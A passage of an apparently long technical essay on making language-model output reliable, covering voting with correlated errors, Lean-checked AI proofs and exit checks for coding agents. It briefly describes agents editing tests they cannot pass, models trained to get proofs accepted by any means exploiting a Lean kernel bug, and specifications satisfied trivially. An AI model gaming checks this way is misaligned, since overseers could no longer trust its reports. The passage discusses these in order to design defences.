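Meyerson and colleagues measured several models on sample steps before committing to the full run. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* gives these estimates for a 95 percent chance of success:

| Model | Wrong answers per step | Lead required | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
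| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |

They picked GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper, but its hosting service was less dependable, which matters over millions of calls. The first vote at each step used temperature 0 and the others 0.1.

Without voting, an error rate of 0.22 percent would produce about 2,300 mistakes over the puzzle. According to the formula, the chance of a perfect run is less than 1 percent if the winning answer must lead by two votes, and about 99 percent if it must lead by three. The actual run was perfect, and the first three votes at each step accounted for nearly all the calls.

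### How independent were the votes?

The formula assumes that p is the same at every step. If p is much lower at a few steps, voting can fail there no matter how well the model does on average.

Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running 10,000 random steps twice, and no step went wrong both times. Each run would be expected to have about 22 wrong answers. If errors were independent, an average of 0.05 steps would go wrong in both runs; if the model always failed on the same steps, about 22 would. The test therefore rules out heavy overlap, but by the rule of three it still allows up to 3 shared errors in 10,000 steps, or about 300 in the full puzzle, where one bad step can ruin the result.

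In the full run, votes were wrong at the same steps more often than independence predicts. The researchers expected the first two votes to both be wrong at one or two steps at most, but they found many more such steps when they allowed long answers and repaired the formatting. Discarding the suspicious answers removed some of these shared errors, which mattered more than the small change in the average error rate.

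Step 10,241 was the worst and took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one peg's list was 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. In the wrong answers the paper prints, the model read this list from the wrong end, took 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. One answer then wrote 13 at the start of the list and another at the end. Votes must match exactly, so the same misreading produced votes for two different answers. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew extra samples.

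Both wrong positions had a larger disk on a smaller one. The program checked that each disk appeared exactly once, but not that the position was legal. A line of ordinary code could have rejected both answers without a vote. The next section covers systems that use such checks to select answers.

### Programs written several times over

Software engineers tried voting long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, separately written programs vote on the result. This is the kind of vote that Butler and Finelli considered, as mentioned in the third section. Knight and Leveson showed in a 1986 experiment that the method is weakened when programs share failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shared failures to programmers reading ambiguous specifications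 the same way and choosing similar designs. Because the gain was small and it meant paying several teams, the method was used in only a few specialised fields.

Language models remove most of that cost. Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 contest problems to twelve models to find out whether programs written by models fail independently. Each model wrote solutions in five programming languages under three styles of prompt. The team discarded programs that failed three basic tests, as an engineer would before putting a version into service.

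They then measured how often two programs failed together. Suppose a problem has T tests, program i fails Fᵢ of them and program j fails Fⱼ. If the failures fell on the tests at random, the expected number of shared failures would be

E = Fᵢ Fⱼ / T

and the statistic compares this with O, the number of tests that both programs really fail:

Z = (O − E) / √V, where V = Fᵢ Fⱼ (T − Fᵢ)(T − Fⱼ) / (T² (T − 1))

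For example, if two programs each fail three tests out of ten, E is 0.9 and √V is 0.7. If they share one failure, Z is about 0.1, which is what chance would produce. If they share all three, Z is 3.

The average was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows. On ordinary inputs, about two thirds of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts. Some of this overlap arises because some tests are harder, so even unrelated programs would tend to fail them together. Treating edge cases separately only partly corrects for that. Whatever the reason for the overlap, a vote still fails on the tests that the programs fail together.

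Nogueira and colleagues counted a program, or a vote among programs, as reliable on a problem if it passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote among three and 0.91 for a vote among five. The gain with five programs was 44 percent of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently, and only 24 percent when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

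The absolute figures need some caution, because the paper's counts imply that only 68 percent of the admitted programs passed every test, and averaging by problem may not explain the whole difference. But whatever the baseline, no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone. The strongest pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.97.

The team also examined roughly 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of using a grid's dimensions when the answer depended on how its values were arranged. On another problem, many programs ran out of time on the same large inputs because they counted through a long loop instead of using a direct formula.

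### Different models, same wrong answers

Multiple-choice questions show the overlap more directly, because two models can choose different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33 percent. On another set of questions with 349 models, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

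Models from the same company agreed more often, but using models from different companies only partly solved the problem. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when their makers and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

This seems to contradict Nogueira and colleagues' finding that the stronger models' programs had more distinctive failures, but the two studies measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs failed the same tests, while Kim and colleagues checked whether two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Strong models could fail together less often and still give the same wrong answer more often when they do.

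In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, 87 percent of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option.

The conclusion that majority voting does not help is a little too strong. The 15 models averaged about 0.75 on their own. The vote beat 11 of them and removed more than a third of a typical model's errors. Voting would help a team that doesn't know which model is best, but a team that has tested the models on its own questions should use the one that scored best.

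Manrique and colleagues also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and suggest that the group "knows" the answer but a vote can't extract it. The figure is weak evidence for this, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7 percent of the time.

### What a panel of nine is worth

Many developers use a panel of models to judge other models' work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on the standard language task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

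Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

Here n is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges can't raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel scored 72.0 percent and its best member 71.8. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right only 91 percent of the time.

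People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings that most annotators didn't share. That makes the test harsher than one with clear answers, but many tasks people give to judging panels are just as debatable.

### The errors that no number of votes removes

A vote gets a question right when the right answer is the most common one, so a high correlation does not always ruin it. If a majority of five runs decides each task, then of the two 80 percent agents from the third section, the one with an 80 percent chance on every task rises to 94 percent, while the one that always solves the same 80 tasks stays at 80 percent.

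*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the general rule that, as more samples from one model vote, accuracy settles at the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a similar result for yes-or-no votes with a shared cause of error. Voting still converges on the right answer, but more slowly, if that cause never pushes the chance of a right vote below one half.

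When a model's most likely answer is wrong, extra votes make the result less accurate. In the first section's example, a model gave the right label with probability 0.4 and the wrong one with probability 0.6. A majority of five calls would be right 32 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 calls about 2 percent.

A team can estimate how far voting could reduce errors in its own product before paying for it. It needs a few hundred cases with known answers and perhaps ten or twenty sampled outputs for each. The share of cases in which the most common answer is wrong is roughly the error rate that would remain with voting.

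Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured this kind of dependence in 174,384 votes by 28 models. The models had to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Li and Hai treat each vote as the result of a hidden score with one part that all voters share and one part of the voter's own. The correlation between two voters' scores, ρ, is 0 if they share nothing and 1 if they share everything. For voters who are each right with probability p above one half, the error of an unlimited majority is

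Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8, a single voter is wrong 20 percent of the time. If ρ is 0.2, an unlimited number of voters brings the error down to 3 percent. If ρ is 0.6, it stops at 14 percent.

Models from different families had an average ρ of about 0.6. Repeated samples from one model at temperature 0.7 had a median ρ of 1.00, and taking a majority vote of three gained almost nothing.

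These figures show how unusual MAKER's puzzle was. Even with unlimited votes, the formula gives a 95 percent chance of a perfect run at GPT-4.1 mini's error rate only if ρ is below about 0.3. The comparison is rough because the formula treats every step alike and allows only two answers. Still, MAKER could not have worked if its repeated answers had been as similar as those in Li and Hai's tests.

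Voting can also control which kind of mistake a system makes, even when the votes are correlated. A company that loses more from approving a bad program than from rejecting a good one can require more than a simple majority for approval. Li and Hai found that setting the threshold according to the cost of each kind of mistake, and adjusting it for correlation, reduced losses by about 16 percent compared with majority rule. Roughly four fifths of that reduction came from considering the costs alone.

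### Why the puzzle suited voting

Voting removes errors that scatter and leaves those that recur. MAKER's designers arranged the task so that most errors would scatter.

First, the researchers gave the model the strategy. It only had to follow a stated rule, so most of its errors were slips, which a fresh attempt usually avoids. Trying again rarely helps when a model lacks the information it needs. Some of the hardest questions on Colombian law, for example, depended on a document the models had not received or on a court ruling from after their training.

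The puzzle's steps were also tiny. Each call made one decision, and the next call started afresh from the position that won the vote. A whole program, by contrast, contains many decisions, including the choice of method, and a model biased toward a slow method will tend to choose it again.

Ordinary code could also check whether two answers matched exactly. Two summaries of a letter would rarely match word for word, so something would have to judge whether they meant the same. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model for that, which would add errors of its own. Exact matching also helps when many wrong answers are possible. The wrong votes can then be split among them, as they were at step 10,241, so the right answer may win with less than half of the votes.

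Varying the input can further reduce the overlap in errors between votes. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that label speakers in recordings of city council meetings. All three use the same model, but each receives different examples or context. Between 24 and 30 percent of each classifier's errors were unique to it, and a majority vote scored 87.7 percent, better than any of the three alone. Meyerson and colleagues propose rewording the prompt between votes for the same purpose. In the programming study, however, asking for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution barely changed which tests the programs failed.

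### A few lines of code can solve it

The obvious objection to MAKER is that solving the Towers of Hanoi doesn't require a language model. The strategy in the prompt is already a complete algorithm. Ordinary code could follow it to produce all 1,048,575 moves in about a second, at practically no cost and without voting.

Meyerson and colleagues accept this and reply that "producing solutions is not the point". They wanted to measure whether a system of model calls can carry out a very long task without a mistake, and they can do so with a puzzle that has a known answer at every step. They also answer the complaint that real tasks can survive a few errors, arguing that a test that allows none forces engineers to deal with rare failures they might otherwise overlook. Step 10,241 supports this argument, because a test of a few thousand steps would probably have missed it.

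The reply is a convincing defence of the experiment, but it gives less support to the paper's larger suggestion that the same approach could handle problems on the scale of organisations and societies. If someone can write a rule down as exactly as this prompt does, a developer should usually turn it into code. A model is most useful when nobody can write such a rule, but then the steps are less likely to have one right answer that a program can compare. Measuring p in advance is also harder, because someone has to establish the right answers first.

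Meyerson and colleagues took a step in that direction by testing the multiplication of large numbers. The model also had to propose how to split each problem, and other calls voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem in the test and 95 percent of the six-digit ones. But multiplication still has an exact answer and a well-known method, and the researchers leave open which important tasks can be divided into steps this small.

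## Mathematical proofs written by a model and checked by a program

A vote compares a model's answers with one another, so it can't remove a mistake that most of them share. A program that tests each answer against fixed rules can remove such mistakes, even if the model is usually wrong. The strictest such programs are proof assistants, which check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language.

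On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so about 9 percent led to a result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases.

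OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

About 45 percent of the 722 papers came with code for Lean, a proof assistant, but the three withdrawn papers did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. This is weaker evidence for formal checking than it seems, because a single mistake caused all three withdrawals, and a mistake in a randomly chosen paper would have had about a 55 percent chance of being in one without code. The way the checker works is a better reason to trust checked proofs.

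### How Lean checks a proof

*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing exact definitions, statements and proofs. Lean's library, Mathlib, holds results that people have already checked and can build on.

A small example shows what the checking involves. Suppose that P implies Q and that Q implies R, and someone wants to prove that P implies R. In Lean, a proof that P implies Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The whole proof is one line:

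```
fun f g p => g (f p)
```

Here f is the proof that P implies Q, g is the proof that Q implies R, and p is a proof of P. So f p is a proof of Q, and g (f p) is a proof of R. If a model wrote f (g p), Lean would reject it, because g takes a proof of Q and p is a proof of P. A sign error would fail in the same way, because the next step would need an equation that the earlier steps did not establish.

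Lean's kernel does this checking. It is a deterministic component of a couple of thousand lines of code, according to the lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. Only the kernel has to be correct for the check to be reliable, no matter how unreliable the model that wrote the proof is.

Checking by program matters because some of these proofs are too long for anyone to read. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how Anthropic's agents took 11 days to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem of about 13 million lines. By November, Anthropic could do the same work in 30 hours. Running the check can still require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at the code, the check ran out of memory on the author's own machine and needed a borrowed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

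Formal checks also find errors that human readers missed. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages. It reported finding 96 errors in 47 published papers during the work, all of them minor and correctable.

A model can also use the checker while it writes. It proposes a step, Lean returns either the remaining goal or an error message, and the model continues or tries again. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. By the product rule from the first section, it has practically no chance of writing the whole proof without a mistake. If Lean rejects each faulty step at once and retries are independent, the model needs about 1,111 attempts on average. Real proofs are harder because the kernel checks only whether a step is valid, not whether it helps complete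 the proof.

### Many attempts and a perfect checker

If the checker never errs, the chance of getting at least one correct proof in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This is the pass@k of the third section, with k = n. The checker also identifies which attempt succeeded. Reaching a 95 percent chance of a correct proof takes 59 attempts when p = 0.05 and about 3,000 when p = 0.001.

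Voting does much worse than checking when the model is usually wrong. In the earlier example, where the right label has probability 0.4, a majority vote over five calls is right 32 percent of the time. With a perfect checker, five calls would yield the right label 92 percent of the time.

The main limit is cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing behind each result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. At $500 per attempt, a problem with a one in a thousand chance of success on each attempt would cost $500,000 on average to solve.

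Another limit is that attempts at the same problem may not be independent. If the model had a 9 percent chance on each of the 4,000 problems, ten attempts at each would solve about 60 percent of them. It probably has a good chance on some problems and none on many others, in which case ten attempts would solve far fewer.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot check that the formal statement says what the mathematician meant.

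Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and the two sides are equal when a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed.

That mistake would do little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A statement that is true but easier than the intended one is more dangerous. In February 2026, a Lean user presented a machine-checked proof as a solution to a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a record of discussions among Lean users, Paul Lezeau replied that the proof only established a trivial bound already in the literature. Someone had wrongly tagged the formal statement as open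 research.

OpenAI's release has a related gap. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code do not state the paper's main theorem in Lean. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its code proves a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covers the main theorem, and Xena's impression is that OpenAI published before finishing some of the formalisations. But a reader who saw only that a paper "has Lean code" could easily think the main theorem was covered. This may also be why published counts differ. Leech and colleagues say 42 percent of the results have a complete certificate, and Quanta Magazine says about a third have formal proofs.

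In December 2026, OpenAI published six papers on shapes that have the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such shape exists. One is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI also claims in the papers that there are infinitely many, but the theorem Lean checked does not cover that claim.

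The difficulty of checking a statement depends mostly on how many definitions it needs. One of OpenAI's October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so an expert can read it in minutes. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all.

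In that case, Xena describes the existence of a proof as the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The theorem says that every finite simple group appears in a certain list. If a faulty definition left a group out of the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But a proof would not rule out a definition that was too broad, which could let groups onto the list that don't belong there and make the theorem easier to prove.

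The Lean tool Comparator addresses part of this problem. A person supplies a trusted file containing the statement, and Comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. This prevents a model from changing the theorem without anyone noticing. But a contributor to the Zulip Chat Archive warns against generating the trusted file automatically from an AI's work, since everything else depends on that file.

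Even a trusted file may leave a loophole if the model has to fill in whether a conjecture is true or false and then prove that the answer is equivalent to the conjecture. The model could give the conjecture itself as the answer, which makes the proof trivial. According to the Comparator entry on Reservoir, Lean's package index, such answers therefore always need a further check, possibly by a person.

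All this takes expert time, which is scarcer than computing power. According to Xena in November, there was no reason to expect OpenAI's formalisations to fail these tests, but nobody had yet run them systematically. Quanta Magazine reports that the formalisations of 26 textbooks Meta announced in May 2026 were full of errors. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalisation effort but worry about calls to do it as fast as possible. They argue that doing it poorly would probably cause lasting damage.

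### A false proof that Lean accepted

The kernel is small, but it can still have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it, although it was invalid. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof three days later to a short proof of "False", from which any statement can be proved. The developers released a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

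Comparator did not protect against the bug, as Lean (2026) acknowledges in its release notes. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had a different one at the time, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

As with voting, the error rates of two proof checkers can't simply be multiplied when someone is searching for a proof that passes both. If each checker missed 1 percent of false proofs and their misses were independent, together they would miss one in 10,000 false proofs drawn at random, but someone searching for a proof that passes both isn't drawing at random.

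The episode is a poor guide to how often ordinary mistakes get through. A mistake such as a sign error is very unlikely to happen to trigger a fault in how Lean handles an obscure kind of definition. The risk is higher with a model that has learned in training to get proofs accepted by any means. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* takes this risk seriously enough to offer a bet that, within a year, an AI-written proof of a significant result will pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before anyone finds the flaw.

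### When the checker makes mistakes

Most checkers are much less strict than Lean. Suppose a checker passes every correct answer and also passes a fraction f of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Chance that an attempt is right (p) | Share right among accepted answers, f = 1% | Share right, f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
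| 5% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |

A checker that accepts one wrong answer in a hundred works well for easy tasks but poorly for very hard ones. If only one attempt in a thousand is correct, the checker will accept about ten wrong answers for every correct one. For 99 percent of accepted answers to be correct at that difficulty, it could accept only about one wrong answer in 100,000.

More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't change the probability that the first answer to pass is right. On an impossible task, where p is zero, 300 attempts at f = 0.01 have a 95 percent chance of producing an accepted answer, which will be wrong. A team that retries until its checks pass should record how many attempts each answer took, because needing many suggests that the task was hard for the model and that the accepted answer deserves less trust.

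The formula also treats f as fixed. If developers train a model against a checker, or let it see the checker's messages and try again, its wrong answers may become more likely to pass.

### Programs that come with proofs

Programmers can use the same approach. They write a formal specification of what a program must do and prove that the program meets it for every input the specification covers, instead of testing a few inputs. Dafny is a programming language built for this, and Verus is a tool that makes it possible in Rust. Both pass most of the proof work to an automatic solver called Z3, while Lean usually needs a more explicit proof.

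*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) tested language models on thousands of formal specifications, asking for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. The tasks differed by language, so the figures don't rank the languages exactly, but Dafny's solver probably accounts for much of its lead. The models are now more than a year old, and the Fermat proof suggests that current ones would do far better in Lean.

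According to slides from Lean (2026), when Microsoft used the solver Z3 to verify whole programs, small edits to the code could break the proofs. This was a serious problem when people had to repair them, but it matters less if a model can do it, since the checker will reject a bad repair.

Writing the specification is still difficult. For a function that sorts a list of numbers, a programmer might require that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before it. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof assistant would certify it. The programmer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same numbers as the input.

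Models can also draft specifications, but a person then has to judge them. In *VERINA*, a set of 189 Lean programming tasks, Ye and colleagues (2025) scored models on specifications, code and proofs separately. The best model got about half the specifications right, and on a single attempt it proved fewer than 5 percent of the programs correct. A model that misreads a request can make the same mistake in the specification and the code, and the proof will then succeed even though the program doesn't do what was asked.

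A proof about a program also assumes that everything beneath the program works. Commenters on Hacker News (2026) discussed a memory bug in Lean's runtime, the software that runs compiled Lean programs. One pointed out that the bug did not cast doubt on mathematical proofs, because it was not in the kernel. But it could still affect a verified program that someone compiled and ran.

Ordinary tests take much less effort than proofs but miss more mistakes. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, about a third of the programs that passed the basic tests failed the full set. Larger test suites also miss mistakes. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found that 7.8 percent of the repairs this coding benchmark had marked as correct failed the software developers' own tests, because the benchmark had run only some of those tests. Counting other errors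 too, they estimated that the benchmark overstated agents' success rates by about 6 percentage points.

For most software, a sensible compromise is to prove the few properties that matter most and test the rest. For example, a hospital might want a proof that its program never releases a record to someone without permission, and rely on tests for the layout of its appointment page. The permission rule is short enough to state exactly, and a single violation could do serious harm.

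### Work that no program can check

In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) asks whether we can learn anything about other work from the mathematics results. Marcus writes that they could be a step towards general intelligence, or only a clever use of Lean in a field where a program can verify the answers. We can't tell which from the release, because although more than half of the papers came without Lean code, OpenAI did not explain what part Lean played in the model's training.

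Developers can use this approach only for tasks that have a checker. No ordinary program can reliably decide whether a summary of a letter is misleading, a reply is tactful, a translation keeps the tone of the original, or a job applicant would do well. People can judge these things, but they are slow and often disagree. Using a second model as the judge brings back the problem of shared errors described in the previous section.

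Ordinary code can still check parts of many such tasks. For example, a program can confirm that every date and amount in a summary also appears in the letter. Suppose this check passes all the good summaries and half of the bad ones. If 90 percent of the summaries are good to begin with, about 95 percent of those that pass will be good. If only 40 percent are good to begin with, about 57 percent of those that pass will be good, and a person would still have to read every summary that passes.

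## A coding agent changing a payment system

Most changes to software are easier to check than a summary and harder to check than a proof. Nobody can state everything a good change should do, but ordinary code can test much of it. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, by Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, proposes a way to let a coding agent work freely on a change while controlling what enters the company's real program. In their main example, an agent must make a payment system reject invalid bank account numbers.

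The account numbers use the international IBAN format, which starts with a two-letter country code and two check digits. To test an IBAN, a program moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (from 10 for A to 35 for Z), and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. A single mistyped digit always changes the remainder, so the test catches it. The IBAN must also be the right length for its country.

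Other programs send payments through the system's API. The requirement, REQ-142, is that the API must respond to an invalid IBAN with status code 422, which means the server understood the request but can't process its contents.

### From one accepted state to the next

The agent starts from an accepted state, written s⁻. Here, this is an approved version of the code, together with the requirement and the team's quality rules. The agent then works in a "variation space", B, where it can try several approaches, call tools and discard drafts. Nothing it produces there counts as part of the real program yet. At the end, an exit check, G, decides whether the result becomes the new accepted state, s⁺:

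s⁻ → B → G → s⁺

Mandl and colleagues call this arrangement a Deterministic Envelope. The rule for accepting states stays the same, but two runs can still end in different accepted states, so the name may suggest more determinism than the design provides.

That rule looks at only part of the agent's work. A function π, called a projection, reduces a result y to the properties that matter to later steps. For a code change, these might be the test results, any changes to the API, new outside libraries, security warnings and the list of edited files. The projection leaves out variable names, comments and the structure of the code. If C is the set of exit conditions, the acceptance rule is

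accept y if and only if π(y) satisfies C

Two results y and y′ are process-equivalent if

π(y) = π(y′)

Two acceptable results don't have to be equivalent. For example, one run might add a library from the company's approved list while the other adds none. Both can pass the exit check, but π records a different set of libraries for each.

The team chooses π and C before the run so that nobody can later dismiss an awkward difference as unimportant. It also records the prompt, the model version and settings, and the agent's tools and permissions, and keeps them all fixed until the run ends.

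### Seven conditions and three runs

The payment example has seven exit conditions:

| | Condition | How the team checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The API refuses invalid IBANs with code 422 | Acceptance tests written for REQ-142 |
| 2 | Everything that worked before still works | The existing regression tests |
| 3 | The change adds no unapproved library | Comparison with the approved list |
| 4 | The API's public definition stays the same | Comparison of the definition before and after |
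| 5 | The change adds no security warning of medium or higher severity | A program that scans the code without running it |
| 6 | The agent has edited only the payments folder | The list of changed files |
| 7 | The acceptance tests for REQ-142 are unchanged | Comparison of the test files before and after |

Many teams already run checks like those in conditions 2 to 6 on every change, so the main extra work is writing the acceptance tests. Condition 7 exists because an agent that can't make a test pass might edit the test. The team also denies the agent write access to those tests, to the list of approved libraries and to the settings of the system that runs the checks.

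Mandl and colleagues then imagine three runs from the same starting state. In the first, the agent writes the validation code itself and meets all seven conditions, so its change becomes part of the program. In the second, it uses an outside library that isn't on the approved list. This fails condition 3, so the exit check rejects the change even if the code works. In the third, the agent structures the validation code differently and again meets every condition. The first and third results have the same projection, so they are process-equivalent even though the code differs.

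The conditions depend on each other more than they appear to in the table. A program that refused every account number would satisfy condition 1. It would fail condition 2 only if an existing test makes a payment to a valid IBAN and checks that it succeeds.

Old tests can also block a correct change. Suppose one of them sends a payment to a made-up account number such as "DE123", which the system used to accept. Correct validation makes that test fail. If the test file is outside the payments folder, the agent can't fix it, so no correct change can pass the exit check. Mandl and colleagues recommend letting an agent stop and ask for a review in such situations, because forcing it to produce a result encourages guessing.

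### Account numbers in lowercase

Neither REQ-142 nor the acceptance tests settle whether an IBAN in lowercase letters is valid. One version of the code might convert the letters to capitals before dividing by 97, and accept the number. Another might look up each letter in a table that contains only capitals, and reject the number. Both versions can meet all seven conditions.

The two versions can also have the same projection, which makes them process-equivalent by definition, even though a customer who types in lowercase can pay with only one of them. How well the definition works depends on the choice of π, and Mandl and colleagues offer no general method for deriving π from a requirement. If π leaves out too much, it hides differences that matter, but if it includes too much, it counts harmless differences and takes away the freedom that the design was meant to give the agent.

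The proposed remedy is to refine the requirement and add a condition for later changes. This works once someone has noticed the gap. Spaces raise the same problem, since people often write IBANs in groups of four characters. A team that has just decided how to handle lowercase letters may not think of spaces.

Variation between runs could help find such gaps. A team could run the agent several times, keep every version that passes, and test them all on the same large set of unusual inputs. If two versions produce different results for the same input, the requirement probably doesn't cover that case. As with voting, the method finds nothing if every version makes the same choice.

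### Where to put the check

Checking after every model call would be slow and would block many outputs over differences that don't affect the final result, but checking too late may let other people or programs build on work that is then rejected. Mandl and colleagues therefore place the boundary where a result can first affect something outside the agent's own workspace. A long process can have several such boundaries, such as the accepted requirement, the reviewed code, the tested build and the approved release. If a later stage fails, the team restarts from the last accepted state rather than the beginning.

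How strict the check should be depends on how easily the team can judge the result and whether it can undo the effect:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Give the agent wide freedom and accept results automatically | Accept results, then check a sample or review them later |
| Irreversible | Give the agent little freedom and check strictly before the effect | Have a person approve, or don't use a model at this step |

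An agent's edits to a separate copy of the payment code are easy to check automatically and easy to undo (top left). The text of a help page about the new error message is easy to correct but hard to judge automatically (top right). Sending money is often irreversible, but a program can easily compare the recipient with a list of approved accounts (bottom left). A letter refusing a customer's claim about a disputed payment is hard to judge and hard to take back (bottom right).

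The same change can move from one row of the grid to the other. A team can restore the old payment code within minutes, but if the new code rejects valid account numbers for a day, some people will receive their wages late, and restoring the old code won't undo that. The strictest check should therefore come before the new code is released and starts handling real payments.

Commercial coding agents apply their checks at different points. According to Mandl and colleagues, who compared the vendors' documentation in October 2026, Claude Code intercepts individual actions, and its settings determine which kinds need a person's approval. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on an isolated copy of the code with restricted network access, and it can't approve or merge its own changes. Intercepting actions can stop a harmful command before it runs. Working on an isolated copy interrupts the agent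 less, but it relies on the isolation to contain the effects of anything the agent does before review.

### After a rejection

Srinivasan's *A Methodology for Selecting and Composing Runtime Architecture Patterns* describes the same boundary as a contract with four parts. A proposer (the model) suggests an action, a verifier checks it, a commit step carries it out, and a reject signal reports a refusal. The reject signal is the easiest part for teams to neglect, but a program that refuses a bad result still has to do something next.

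Thompson (2025), in *Managing the Stochastic*, has the model try again. Each generation step comes with a guard function, a piece of ordinary code that returns pass or fail together with an explanation. After a failure, the workflow stays at the same step and the explanation goes into the next prompt. After a pass, the workflow moves on. If every attempt passes with probability at least ε, and the task has K steps, the number of attempts to allow at each step for an overall success probability of δ is

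R ≥ ln(1 − δ^(1/K)) / ln(1 − ε)

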